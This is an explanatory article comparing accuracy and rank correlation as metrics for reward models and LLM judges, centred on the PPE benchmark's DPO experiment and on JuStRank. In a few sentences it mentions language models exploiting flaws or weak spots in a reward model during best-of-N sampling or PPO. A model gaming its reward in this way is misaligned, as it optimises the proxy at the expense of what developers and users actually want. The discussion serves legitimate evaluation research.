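# Accuracy and Spearman correlation as metrics for reward models: choosing responses and ranking language models

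## Reward models, judges and the two scores

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) instructed to score a response or choose between two. Both are called preference proxies because they stand in for human preference. Developers want such proxies because asking people is slow and expensive. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) needed scores for about 35 million responses in one part of their experiments, far more than human annotators could read.

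A reward model scores each response separately, and the response with the higher score counts as the preferred one. A pairwise judge sees both responses at once and picks the better one. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, describes this difference. Some judges give scores instead. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini rate, from 1 to 5, qualities such as fluency and coherence in passages that language models had written to fill gaps in stories.

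Most reward models learn from pairs of responses in which an annotator has marked the better one. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If two responses to the same prompt have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, then in the model's simplest form the probability that people prefer the response with score $r_i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

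If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two jobs for preference proxies. Researchers train reward models to use in training language models, and they prompt LLM judges to evaluate other language models. A judge can also label training data, and a reward model can also rank language models, but training and evaluation are quite different jobs.

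### Comparing responses from one language model

In training, the proxy compares one language model's responses to the same prompt. This usually happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model learns to write responses that a reward model scores highly.

The simplest method, best-of-N sampling, does not train the language model. It draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. With a good reward model, the chosen response improves as N grows, but Frick and colleagues note that a larger N also makes it more likely that one of the responses exploits a flaw in the reward model.

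Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, to make the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. A reward model can supply the pairs. Frick and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from a single language model, then took the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the response at a randomly drawn rank as the rejected one.

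Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the language model's weights in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity that PPO maximises as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

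Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the language model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same model before training. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Two related algorithms, RLOO and GRPO, maximise the same quantity.

Adding ten points to every score for one prompt would not change the outcome of any of these methods. Best-of-N would keep the same response, DPO would get the same pairs, and the PPO objective would rise by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy's weights. A proxy used in training therefore has to compare responses to the same prompt correctly, but it doesn't have to rank language models.

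### Comparing systems

Evaluation uses the proxy to rank different language models, here called systems, by combining its judgments of many responses from each.

Han and Kim (2026) show the full procedure in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They had five LLM judges decide 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a request to two anonymous systems and vote for the better response. Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders, because judges can favour a position. If a judge picked a different system the second time, the battle counted as a tie.

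The simplest summary of such verdicts is the win rate, the share of comparisons that one system wins against another. Han and Kim score each comparison 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, then take the mean. A mean above 0.5 means the system wins more often than it loses.

Win rates can mislead when there are many systems, because a system that happens to meet weak opponents wins more often. The Bradley-Terry model helps here too, applied to systems instead of responses. Each system $i$ gets a strength $\theta_i$, the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is $1/(1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)})$, and fitting finds the strengths that best account for all the results together. A win over a strong system then raises a system's strength more than a win over a weak one. The method can also rank systems when some pairs never meet. The nine systems in Han and Kim's study form 36 possible pairs,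 of which only 33 had battles in the sample, and the fitted strengths still ranked all nine. Han and Kim fitted one ranking to the human votes and one to each judge's verdicts, then measured how closely the rankings agreed.

### Accuracy, Spearman and Kendall

Accuracy, without further qualification, is the share of response pairs in which the proxy prefers the response that the reference label prefers. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building reward models for Chinese, has the standard formula. For $N$ pairs, with $r_w^i$ the score of the preferred response in pair $i$ and $r_l^i$ the score of the other,

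$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[r_w^i > r_l^i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it fails. Coin-flipping gets 0.5. If annotators have ranked several responses to a prompt, the evaluator first breaks the ranking into pairs, so that five responses make ten pairs.

Reference labels may come from a single user's vote, as on Chatbot Arena, or from a program that checks whether an answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. Frick and colleagues use both human votes and such programs. In synthetic experiments, a second reward model supplies the labels instead of a human. Razin and colleagues warn that the source of the responses matters too, because accuracy may mislead when the test prompts and responses differ much from those in training.

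Accuracy ignores how much two responses differ in quality, so a proxy loses as much for misordering two nearly equal responses as for preferring gibberish to a good answer. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) includes a weighted version, in which each pair counts in proportion to the gap in true quality, but reward-model benchmarks generally report the unweighted version.

Spearman correlation measures agreement between two rankings. It runs from -1 (one ranking is the reverse of the other) to 1 (they are identical). With $n$ items and no ties the formula, as in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), is

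$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \cdots + d_n^2)}{n\,(n^2 - 1)}$$

Each $d$ is the gap between an item's place in one ranking and its place in the other.

Kendall's tau covers the same range but works by counting pairs. Call a pair concordant if both rankings put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

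Suppose people rank five systems and a judge ranks the same five, swapping the top two and the bottom two.

| System | Rank by people | Rank by judge | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | -1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | -1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the Spearman correlation is 1 - (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8. Five systems form ten pairs. The judge orders eight of them correctly and reverses two, A with B and D with E, so tau is (8 - 2)/10 = 0.6. The share of pairs in the right order is 8/10 = 0.8, which equals the Spearman correlation only by coincidence.

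Suppose a second judge ranks the five systems 3, 1, 2, 4, 5, so that A falls from first place to third and the rest keep their order. It also gets two pairs wrong (A with B, A with C), so tau is again 0.6 and the share of correct pairs again 0.8. But the squared differences are now 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 6, and Spearman drops to 0.7. It drops because squaring gives more weight to one displacement of two places than to two displacements of one place. Otherwise, tau and Spearman usually rise and fall together.

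Tau and the share of correct pairs are tied more tightly than that. Write $T = n(n-1)/2$ for the number of pairs. If neither ranking has ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, so $D = T - C$, and

$$\tau = \frac{C - (T - C)}{T} = 2\,\frac{C}{T} - 1$$

$C/T$ is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order. Tau therefore equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, which in the example is 2 × 0.8 - 1 = 0.6. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, also treat the two as equivalent up to scaling and shifting. Both metrics rank judges in the same order when the judges are compared on the same systems.

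The judges in the study by Han and Kim had Kendall's tau values between 0.167 and 0.889 against the human ranking. A tau of 0.889 means that 34 of the 36 pairs of systems were in the right order, and a tau of 0.167 means that 21 were, only three more than random guessing would get on average. The corresponding Spearman correlations were 0.967 and 0.217.

The simple relation does not hold when there are ties. Researchers in machine translation have long tested automatic metrics, which score translations much as reward models score responses, and they have changed how they treat ties more than once. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023) describes an early variant of tau that dropped pairs people had tied but counted a tie by the metric as an error. *Ties Matter* (2023) proposes a pairwise accuracy that gives credit for correctly predicted ties,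 partly because a share between 0 and 1 is easier to read than tau.

Having few systems also makes the score coarse. With five systems, pairwise accuracy can take only eleven values, and swapping two neighbours changes tau by 0.2. Thompson and colleagues found that 21 translation metrics, tested on 14 systems, received only 11 distinct scores. They proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which gives partial credit instead of marking each comparison right or wrong. The credit depends on how closely the metric's statistical confidence in the comparison matches that of the human ratings.

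### Two differences in one comparison

When people contrast accuracy with Spearman correlation for reward models and judges, they mix two differences. The first is the statistic, which is either the share of pairs ordered correctly or a rank correlation. The second is the unit being compared, which is either a single response or a whole system. Researchers have used all four combinations of statistic and unit.

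| Unit | Share of pairs in the right order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Accuracy in the usual sense. Frick and colleagues count how often a proxy agrees with the human vote on a pair of responses. | Wen and colleagues rank five responses to a prompt by proxy score and by reference score, compute Spearman, and average over prompts. |
| Systems | Pairwise accuracy on systems. Thompson and colleagues describe its use at WMT, a yearly machine translation contest, to check whether metrics order pairs of translation systems as human raters do. | Spearman in the usual sense. Han and Kim correlate each judge's ranking of nine systems with the ranking from human votes. |

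Most disputes over the two scores compare the top left cell with the bottom right one, as do Frick and colleagues, whose benchmark reports both side by side. Much of this pairing is habit, since work on machine translation does the reverse. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* uses accuracy for systems and Kendall's tau for single segments of text, whereas people who build reward models customarily use accuracy for single responses and rank correlation for models. *GEMBA-MQM* (2023), also on translation, supports accuracy for systems because people mostly want to use a metric to find out which of two systems is better, for instance before they put a new one into production.

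Changing the statistic while keeping the unit fixed seems to matter little. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and used each in turn to represent human preference, with the other nine as imperfect proxies. They then tested how well various scores, each computed on five responses per prompt, predicted how well a language model would do after optimisation against the proxy. For best-of-N, the correlation with that outcome was 0.664 for Spearman, 0.665 for Kendall's tau and 0.656 for accuracy. For PPO, the figures were 0.680, 0.686 and 0.671. By the identity above, tau and accuracy should be equal except for the effects of ties and sampling, so a gap of 0.01 probably means very little.

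Changing the unit is another matter. Hossain and colleagues set out the difference in two formulas. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of scores, one from people and one from a proxy, with a row for each of $n$ prompts and a column for each system, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be any correlation. Then

$$r_{\text{response}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{C}(X_i, Y_i), \qquad r_{\text{system}} = \mathcal{C}(\bar{X}, \bar{Y})$$

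where $X_i$ is the row for prompt $i$ and $\bar{X}$ holds each system's average over all prompts. The response-level figure correlates first and averages afterwards. The system-level figure averages first, and whatever cancels in the averaging never reaches the correlation.

Suppose people prefer system A's response to system B's on 70 of 100 prompts. A judge also prefers A's response on 70, but the 30 on which it prefers B's are all prompts where people prefer A's. The judge agrees with people on only 40 prompts, which is worse than random guessing, yet it gives A the same win rate as people do and ranks the two systems correctly. Now suppose people prefer A's response on 52 prompts, and a different judge agrees with them on 90 of the 100. If all ten of its errors go against A, then A wins only 42 comparisons, and the judge ranks the systems in the wrong order despite its 90% accuracy.

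## The case for accuracy in training and Spearman correlation in evaluation

If a proxy can rank systems well while misjudging single responses, or the reverse, an obvious remedy is to pick the score that suits the task. Frick and colleagues proposed this in October 2024, when they released Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark for reward models and LLM judges. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the accompanying blog post from LMArena (which runs Chatbot Arena), plots accuracy against Spearman correlation. They observe that the two scores seem to measure different aspects of a proxy. They write that accuracy "may be better for tasks that rank individual responses (like training)", and that Spearman correlation may be better for tasks that rank models, like evaluation.

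The choice of metric depends on what the proxy is used for, not on whether it is a judge or a reward model. Frick and colleagues want high correlation with the human ranking when a judge ranks systems, but they would use accuracy when it has to reproduce individual people's choices, as they would for a reward model.

They hedge both halves of the rule with "may", and they support only the training half with an experiment. For the evaluation half, they argue that a well-aligned judge should be able to reproduce the ranking of systems that people's votes produce.

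### What PPE measures

To build the human preference set, one of PPE's two datasets, Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 battles from Chatbot Arena so that each system appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, then drew 16,038 battles from the rest. These battles involve 20 systems, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. The prompts are in more than 121 languages, and a little over half are in English. Frick and colleagues preferred systems that had already gone through RLHF because they expected those systems' responses to be harder for a proxy to distinguish.

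They compute seven scores on these battles. Accuracy leaves out the battles that voters called a tie. Spearman correlation and Kendall's tau compare the proxy's ranking of the 20 systems with the human one. Row-wise Pearson correlation compares each system's row of win rates against the other 19 under the proxy with the same row from human votes. Pearson correlation runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The other three scores deal with confidence. One of them, separability, is the share of system pairs that the proxy can tell apart with statistical confidence, whether or not it puts them in the right order.

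In the correctness set, programs check the answers instead of voters. Frick and colleagues took up to 500 prompts from each of five existing benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. They had four language models answer each prompt 32 times. They then dropped prompts on which a model was always right or always wrong, and most of those on which it was right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. This left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses.

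On this set they draw best-of-N curves, which show how often the response the proxy scores highest is correct as N rises from 1 to 32. Three scores summarise each curve: its highest point, its value at 32, and its average distance from what a perfect proxy would achieve. A fourth, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well the proxy's scores separate correct from incorrect responses. The fifth is accuracy on pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. This score also works for judges, whereas asking a judge to compare 32 responses at once would be impractical.

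The correctness set looks more like training, because all 32 responses to a prompt come from the same language model. In the human preference set, the two responses in a battle come from different systems, which never happens in training. Frick and colleagues recommend accuracy for training, but the accuracy that did best in their experiment was measured on the human preference set.

### Where the scores disagree

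The table below shows three of the 29 proxies that Frick and colleagues tested on the human preference set. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B is a reward model with 27 billion parameters. The longer-answer rule is a baseline that always prefers the longer response. The last column is calculated from their Kendall's tau values, given that 20 systems form 190 pairs.

| Proxy | Accuracy | Spearman | System pairs in the right order |
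|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.955 | 175 of 190 |
| Longer-answer rule | 59.8% | 0.335 | 123 of 190 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 67.3% | 0.967 | 179 of 190 |

The Skywork model has the lowest accuracy of all 29 proxies, below even the rule of picking the longer answer. Yet it has the highest Spearman correlation of any reward model, and only four judges score higher. Its correlation is close to that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which agrees with voters about eleven percentage points more often. Skywork probably ranks systems well despite its low accuracy because errors that fall evenly on all systems cancel out in each system's average, whereas picking the longer answer consistently favours the systems that write at length.

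These figures come from a table that the paper captions "Overall" and LMArena captions as the results for hard prompts only. The paper's caption is right, because averaging the separate accuracies for English and non-English prompts, weighted by the number of prompts, gives almost exactly the same figures. On the prompts that are actually in the hard category, the two metrics still disagree, but much less. The Skywork model has an accuracy of 56.2% and a Spearman correlation of 0.890 on those prompts, the longer-answer rule has 59.7% and 0.587, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 69.3% and 0.955.

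These are also extreme cases. Across all 29 proxies, accuracy and Spearman have a Pearson correlation of about 0.61 (calculated here from the published table), so a proxy that does well on one usually does fairly well on the other. The choice between them matters most among proxies of moderate or low accuracy, since all nine proxies with an accuracy above 65.5% also have a Spearman correlation above 0.93.

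### The training experiment

To find out which score predicts the result of training, Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, using a different reward model for each. They chose popular, general-purpose reward models with high scores on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, because they expected those to be the hardest to tell apart.

Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from the same pool of Arena battles as the human preference set, and 1,000 came from the general-knowledge and mathematics benchmarks. Each of the nine reward models ranked the same 16 responses to a prompt, and its ranking determined the pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The rank of the rejected response was drawn at random, with the same draw used for all nine models. The nine training runs therefore differed only in how the reward model ordered the responses.

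Frick and colleagues then put the nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names, together with three unmodified Llama models for comparison. Over six days in September 2024, users cast 12,190 votes on battles between these twelve models. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to convert the votes into Arena scores.

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Spearman | Arena score after training |
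|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.56 | 0.932 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.59 | 0.905 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.05 | 0.761 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.12 | 0.690 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.57 | 0.892 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.37 | 0.881 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.62 | 0.955 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.00 | 0.764 | 1173 |
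| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.28 | 0.860 | 1172 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178 without this training, and each score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ten points either way. Only the top four reward models produced a clear improvement. Training with the best one raised the score by 38 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of battles against the original model. The bottom four may have had no effect or made the model slightly worse.

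The Skywork model with 27 billion parameters is strong evidence against using Spearman correlation to choose a reward model for training. It ranked the 20 systems better than any other reward model in the experiment, but training with it produced no improvement that voters noticed. The OffsetBias model had the worst Spearman correlation of the nine, yet training with it added 22 points. Accuracy didn't reliably predict the training results either, since OffsetBias had the second-lowest accuracy and came fourth, while the smaller Skywork model had the third-highest accuracy and came sixth.

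Frick and colleagues correlated every score in PPE with the Arena scores after training. On the human preference set, accuracy was the best predictor. Row-wise Pearson correlation, separability and one other confidence score had some predictive power, but Spearman and Kendall had almost none. Scores from the correctness set predicted the Arena scores less well than accuracy on the human preference set did. Mathematics was the most informative of the five correctness subjects.

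Some voters like long or heavily formatted answers, so Frick and colleagues repeated the analysis with Arena scores adjusted for length and formatting. The correlations for the human preference set fell slightly, and those for the correctness set stayed the same.

A reward model's score on RewardBench is also its accuracy on pairs of a better and a worse response, yet among these nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the result of training. The negative correlation may not mean much, because Frick and colleagues had selected the nine for doing well on RewardBench, which leaves little variation in their scores. Still, the usefulness of an accuracy depends on the pairs used to measure it. Frick and colleagues argue that their pairs are better because they contain real responses and real votes, whereas benchmark builders often make the rejected response by deliberately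 damaging a good one.

### Granularity and weak spots

Frick and colleagues suggest granularity as one possible reason that accuracy predicted best. Accuracy is computed on each preference separately. Spearman and Kendall compare only the rankings of systems, after the proxy's preferences have been pooled by system. Row-wise Pearson correlation lies in between, because it pools preferences within each pair of systems. DPO learns from individual pairs of responses, so a score computed on individual pairs would plausibly better predict the result.

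If they are right, predictive power should fall as the pooling gets coarser. The Pearson correlations below, between each score and the Arena score after training, check this. They are new calculations from the paper's tables and don't appear in the paper.

| Score on the human preference set | Correlation with the result, nine reward models | Without the two Athene models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.28 |
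| Row-wise Pearson | 0.33 | -0.42 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.06 | -0.52 |
| Spearman | -0.05 | -0.62 |

The order matches what the granularity explanation predicts in both columns. Kendall's tau is pairwise accuracy on another scale, so an accuracy computed on systems would have predicted the result of training as badly as tau did. Spearman correlation failed in this experiment because it compared systems instead of responses.

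PPE reports accuracy separately for six categories: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, mathematics, and battles between similar responses. Frick and colleagues also found that, with the categories on a common scale, a score near a reward model's lowest predicted the result of training better than its average or highest score. This held for nearly every metric. For accuracy, the correlation with the training result peaked at 0.80.

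Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, for example, has an accuracy of 61.9% on instruction-following prompts, slightly above the average of the nine reward models, but only 57.9% on coding prompts, where just one of the nine does worse. The model trained with it came last.

Frick and colleagues think that a language model can exploit any area in which its reward model is weak. That would be a good explanation for PPO, where the language model keeps writing new responses and can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. It fits their own experiment less well, because DPO used a fixed set of responses written before training began, so the language model could not search for flaws in the reward model. A simpler explanation is that a reward model that is inaccurate on code produces bad training pairs for code, and voters then notice the bad code.

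The effect of weak spots is also small. Recalculating it from the published category scores, with the scale set by the nine reward models, gives a correlation of about 0.76 for the worst category and 0.61 for the best. Nine reward models are too few to establish a difference of that size. The 0.80 figure is the highest point on a curve that Frick and colleagues drew after seeing the outcome, so it probably overstates how well the same summary would work on new reward models.

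### How much nine reward models can show

A correlation from nine points is very uncertain. The usual way to estimate by how much is to convert the correlation $r$ to

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of points. For nine reward models that is 0.41. A correlation of 0.71 has a $z$ of 0.88, so the 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.08 to 1.68. Converting back gives an interval for the correlation of 0.08 to 0.93. Accuracy might be a nearly perfect predictor or an almost useless one. For Spearman the interval is -0.69 to 0.63, which is compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

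The two intervals overlap a lot, but the overlap is a poor guide to whether the correlations differ, because both involve the same nine outcomes. Williams's test accounts for this and gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference between 0.71 and -0.05. This is some evidence that accuracy predicted better than Spearman, though it falls short of the conventional 0.05 threshold. The test also doesn't account for the other correlations in the paper, which reports them for seven scores in seven categories of human preference data, plus five scores on five correctness benchmarks. With so many correlations on nine points, some were bound to look strong by chance.

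Other reasonable calculations give similar results. With scores for hard prompts only, the correlations are 0.75 for accuracy and -0.14 for Spearman. With Arena scores adjusted for length and formatting, they are 0.66 and -0.10, and with ranks instead of raw values, they are 0.67 and 0.12. Mean accuracy on the correctness set is about 0.66, slightly below accuracy on human votes.

The choice of reward models matters much more. Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B have the highest accuracy and took the top two places after training. Without them, accuracy's correlation with the outcome falls from 0.71 to 0.28 (interval -0.60 to 0.85), and Spearman correlation's falls from -0.05 to -0.62 (interval -0.94 to 0.25).

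There are two reasons to look at the results without Athene. First, four of PPE's nine authors (Frick, Li, Jiao and Zhu) also developed the Athene models. This doesn't suggest manipulation, and the votes were blind, but an outside reader would want the main result to hold without the authors' own reward models. Second, the two Athene models are closely related, so they are likely to succeed or fail together and shouldn't count as independent evidence. InternLM2 and Skywork also have two models each in the experiment, so the nine reward models come from only six families.

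On the other hand, dropping the two most accurate reward models is a harsh test. Removing the top of a range usually weakens a correlation, even where the relationship is real, and identifying the best models should count in a predictor's favor. Accuracy seems to have identified the best reward models but not to have ordered the rest. If the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, which has the lowest accuracy, is also dropped, the remaining six have accuracies between 59.1% and 62.4%, and the correlation with the outcome is 0.01. In this experiment, accuracy would not have helped someone choose between two reward models that differed by a point or two.

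Even taken at face value, the relationship implies modest gains. On the best-fitting line through all nine points, each additional percentage point of accuracy goes with about four more Arena points, which raises the win rate by a little more than half a percentage point. More votes would have made each Arena score more precise, but the main uncertainty comes from having only nine reward models. Frick and colleagues say they stopped at nine because of the cost.

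They also caution that the result applies to one language model and one algorithm, and that PPO may suffer more from over-optimisation or need different qualities in a reward model altogether. They suggest that the best-of-N scores, which added little here, could be more useful for algorithms with a greater risk of over-optimisation. Later studies have examined the question with other methods. *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmark scores with the results of best-of-N sampling and PPO, and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports only a weak correlation for existing benchmarks.

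### The untested half of the rule

The DPO experiment tested only the training half of the rule. Accuracy succeeded in training and Spearman correlation failed to predict the result, but this doesn't show that Spearman is a good guide to evaluation or that accuracy is a bad one.

The case for Spearman correlation in evaluation has some support even without an experiment. A judge's correlation with the human ranking of 20 systems measures more or less directly how well it ranks systems, at least for those 20 and that mix of prompts. But a developer evaluating a new system needs to know whether the judge will also correctly rank systems outside the 20. One could test this by scoring several judges on one group of systems, having them rank a second group, and checking whether Spearman or accuracy on the first group better predicted agreement with people on the second. The twelve models in the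 DPO experiment could have served as the second group, since people had already ranked them, but Frick and colleagues report no such test.

In their tables, Spearman correlation can change a lot from one kind of prompt to another while accuracy changes little, which gives some reason to doubt that a high correlation on one kind will always hold on others. InternLM2-20B-Reward has a Spearman correlation of 0.573 on easy prompts and 0.911 on coding prompts, with accuracies of 60.4% and 62.1%. For Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the correlation is 0.671 on English prompts and 0.905 on the rest, with accuracies of 57.5% and 61.6%. The longer-answer rule has a correlation of 0.086 on easy prompts and 0.660 on coding prompts.

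Some of this must be noise, since each category contains fewer battles, and a few votes can swap two systems of similar quality. The better judges also vary much less across categories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stays between 0.905 and 0.977 on easy, hard, coding and mathematics prompts. But a reward model that ranks systems well on one kind of prompt may not do so on another. A developer who relies on the overall figure assumes that new prompts will resemble the mix in PPE.

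Both halves of the rule are based on older models and may not hold for newer ones. The 20 systems, the reward models and the judges all date from 2024 or earlier, and the language model in the training experiment was small even then. Newer systems may differ from one another in ways that GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not, and newer reward models may have different weaknesses. PPE's battles could be replaced with new ones from Chatbot Arena, as Frick and colleagues point out, but retesting the link between accuracy and training would require new training runs and new votes.

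## The case for testing judges on whole systems

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) at IBM Research give the fullest defence of the evaluation half of the rule in *JuStRank*. They argue that anyone who wants a judge for ranking systems should test it by having it rank systems, because response-level tests measure how many errors a judge makes but not which systems those errors help or hurt.

Suppose a judge compares responses from 20 systems, and every pair of systems meets equally often. The judge always prefers the worst system's responses, which people prefer only 20% of the time, and it agrees with people on all other comparisons. A tenth of all comparisons involve the worst system, and the judge gets 80% of those wrong, so its accuracy is 92% even though it ranks the worst system first.

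The Spearman correlation in this example is still 0.71 because the other 19 systems keep their order. A single figure for the whole ranking can therefore also hide a serious mistake about one system, which is why Gera and colleagues measure the judge's bias toward each system as well.

AlpacaEval, a tool that ranks systems by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of a reference system, already reports both kinds of score. An early version of its table of candidate judges lists each judge's agreement with human annotators, price and speed. A 2024 version adds the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking of systems and the human one. In that version, GPT-4 with one prompt agrees with the majority of annotators 66.4% of the time and has a Spearman correlation of 0.85. With another prompt, it agrees 65.3% of the time but has a correlation of 0.98. A rule that always picks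 the longest response gets 62.2% and 0.27, much like the longer-answer rule in PPE. Because these correlations come from only nine systems, the developers advise against using them as the main criterion, though they suggest avoiding judges below about 0.7.

### From verdicts to a ranking

JuStRank uses many more systems. Gera and colleagues took the responses of 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts from Arena-Hard and scored them with eight reward models and ten LLMs. Each LLM judged in four different ways, which makes 48 judges, counting the reward models, and about 1.5 million scores. The human ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry fit to about 300,000 Chatbot Arena battles on hard English prompts, and it includes 59 of the 63 systems.

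A reward model simply returns its score. For the LLMs, Gera and colleagues used these four formats:

| Format | What the LLM does | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Rates a response | 0 to 100 |
| Label | Picks one of five labels, from "Very Bad" to "Very Good" | 1 to 5 |
| Token probability | Answers yes or no to whether the response is good | Probability of "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" |
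| Anchor | Compares the response with one that GPT-4-0314 gave to the same prompt | -2 to 2 |

Each judge thus fills a table with a row for each of $K$ prompts and a column for each of $L$ systems. Let $s_{k,l}$ be the score for system $l$ on prompt $k$. To rank the systems, one has to reduce each column to a single number. The simplest choice is the mean (or median) of the column. Another is the win rate, which for system $b$ is

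$$V_b = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l \neq b}\mathbb{1}\left[s_{k,b} > s_{k,l}\right]$$

The win rate of system $b$ is the share of other systems it beats on a prompt, averaged over prompts. The last option treats each of these comparisons as a battle and fits Bradley-Terry strengths. The mean depends on how far apart two scores are, whereas the win rate and Bradley-Terry use only their order.

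The format has a large effect on LLM judges' Kendall's tau values. Gera and colleagues ran an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in tau each choice explains after accounting for the others. The estimate was 0.81 for the choice of LLM and 0.51 for the format. Numbers and labels did best, with average taus of 0.75 and 0.74, compared with 0.71 for the anchor format and 0.68 for token probabilities.

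However, no format is best for every LLM. The interaction between LLM and format had a figure of 0.78, nearly as high as the figure for the LLM itself. GPT-4o reached 0.822 with an anchor and at most 0.774 with numbers, while GPT-4o-mini reached 0.807 with numbers and at most 0.675 with an anchor. A result for "GPT-4o-mini as a judge" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

The method of combining scores had no significant effect on average, but it can make a particular judge much worse at ranking systems. Mistral-Large with token probabilities has a tau of 0.730 with the mean and 0.369 with Bradley-Terry. The likely reason is that token probabilities cluster near 0 or 1. Two good responses might get 0.9998 and 0.9999, a difference that hardly affects the mean but counts as a full win in Bradley-Terry. With labels, the median has the opposite problem, because it gives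 many systems exactly the same score.

### Which judges rank systems well

The table below gives the ten best judges, each with its most successful format and method of combining scores.

| Judge | Format | Combined by | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Label | Win rate | 0.827 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Reward model | Mean | 0.823 |
| GPT-4o | Anchor | Mean | 0.822 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Number | Mean | 0.812 |
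| Mistral-Large | Label | Bradley-Terry | 0.811 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Number | Win rate | 0.807 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | Mean | 0.800 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Number | Win rate | 0.798 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | Mean | 0.786 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Token probability | Mean | 0.778 |

The 59 systems form 1,711 pairs, so even the best judge puts about 150 of them in the wrong order.

Reward models with 8 billion parameters do about as well as LLMs many times their size, although their developers trained them only to compare single responses. If anything, the table understates their performance, because it shows each LLM with the best of about a dozen combinations, chosen after seeing the human ranking, while each reward model had at most four.

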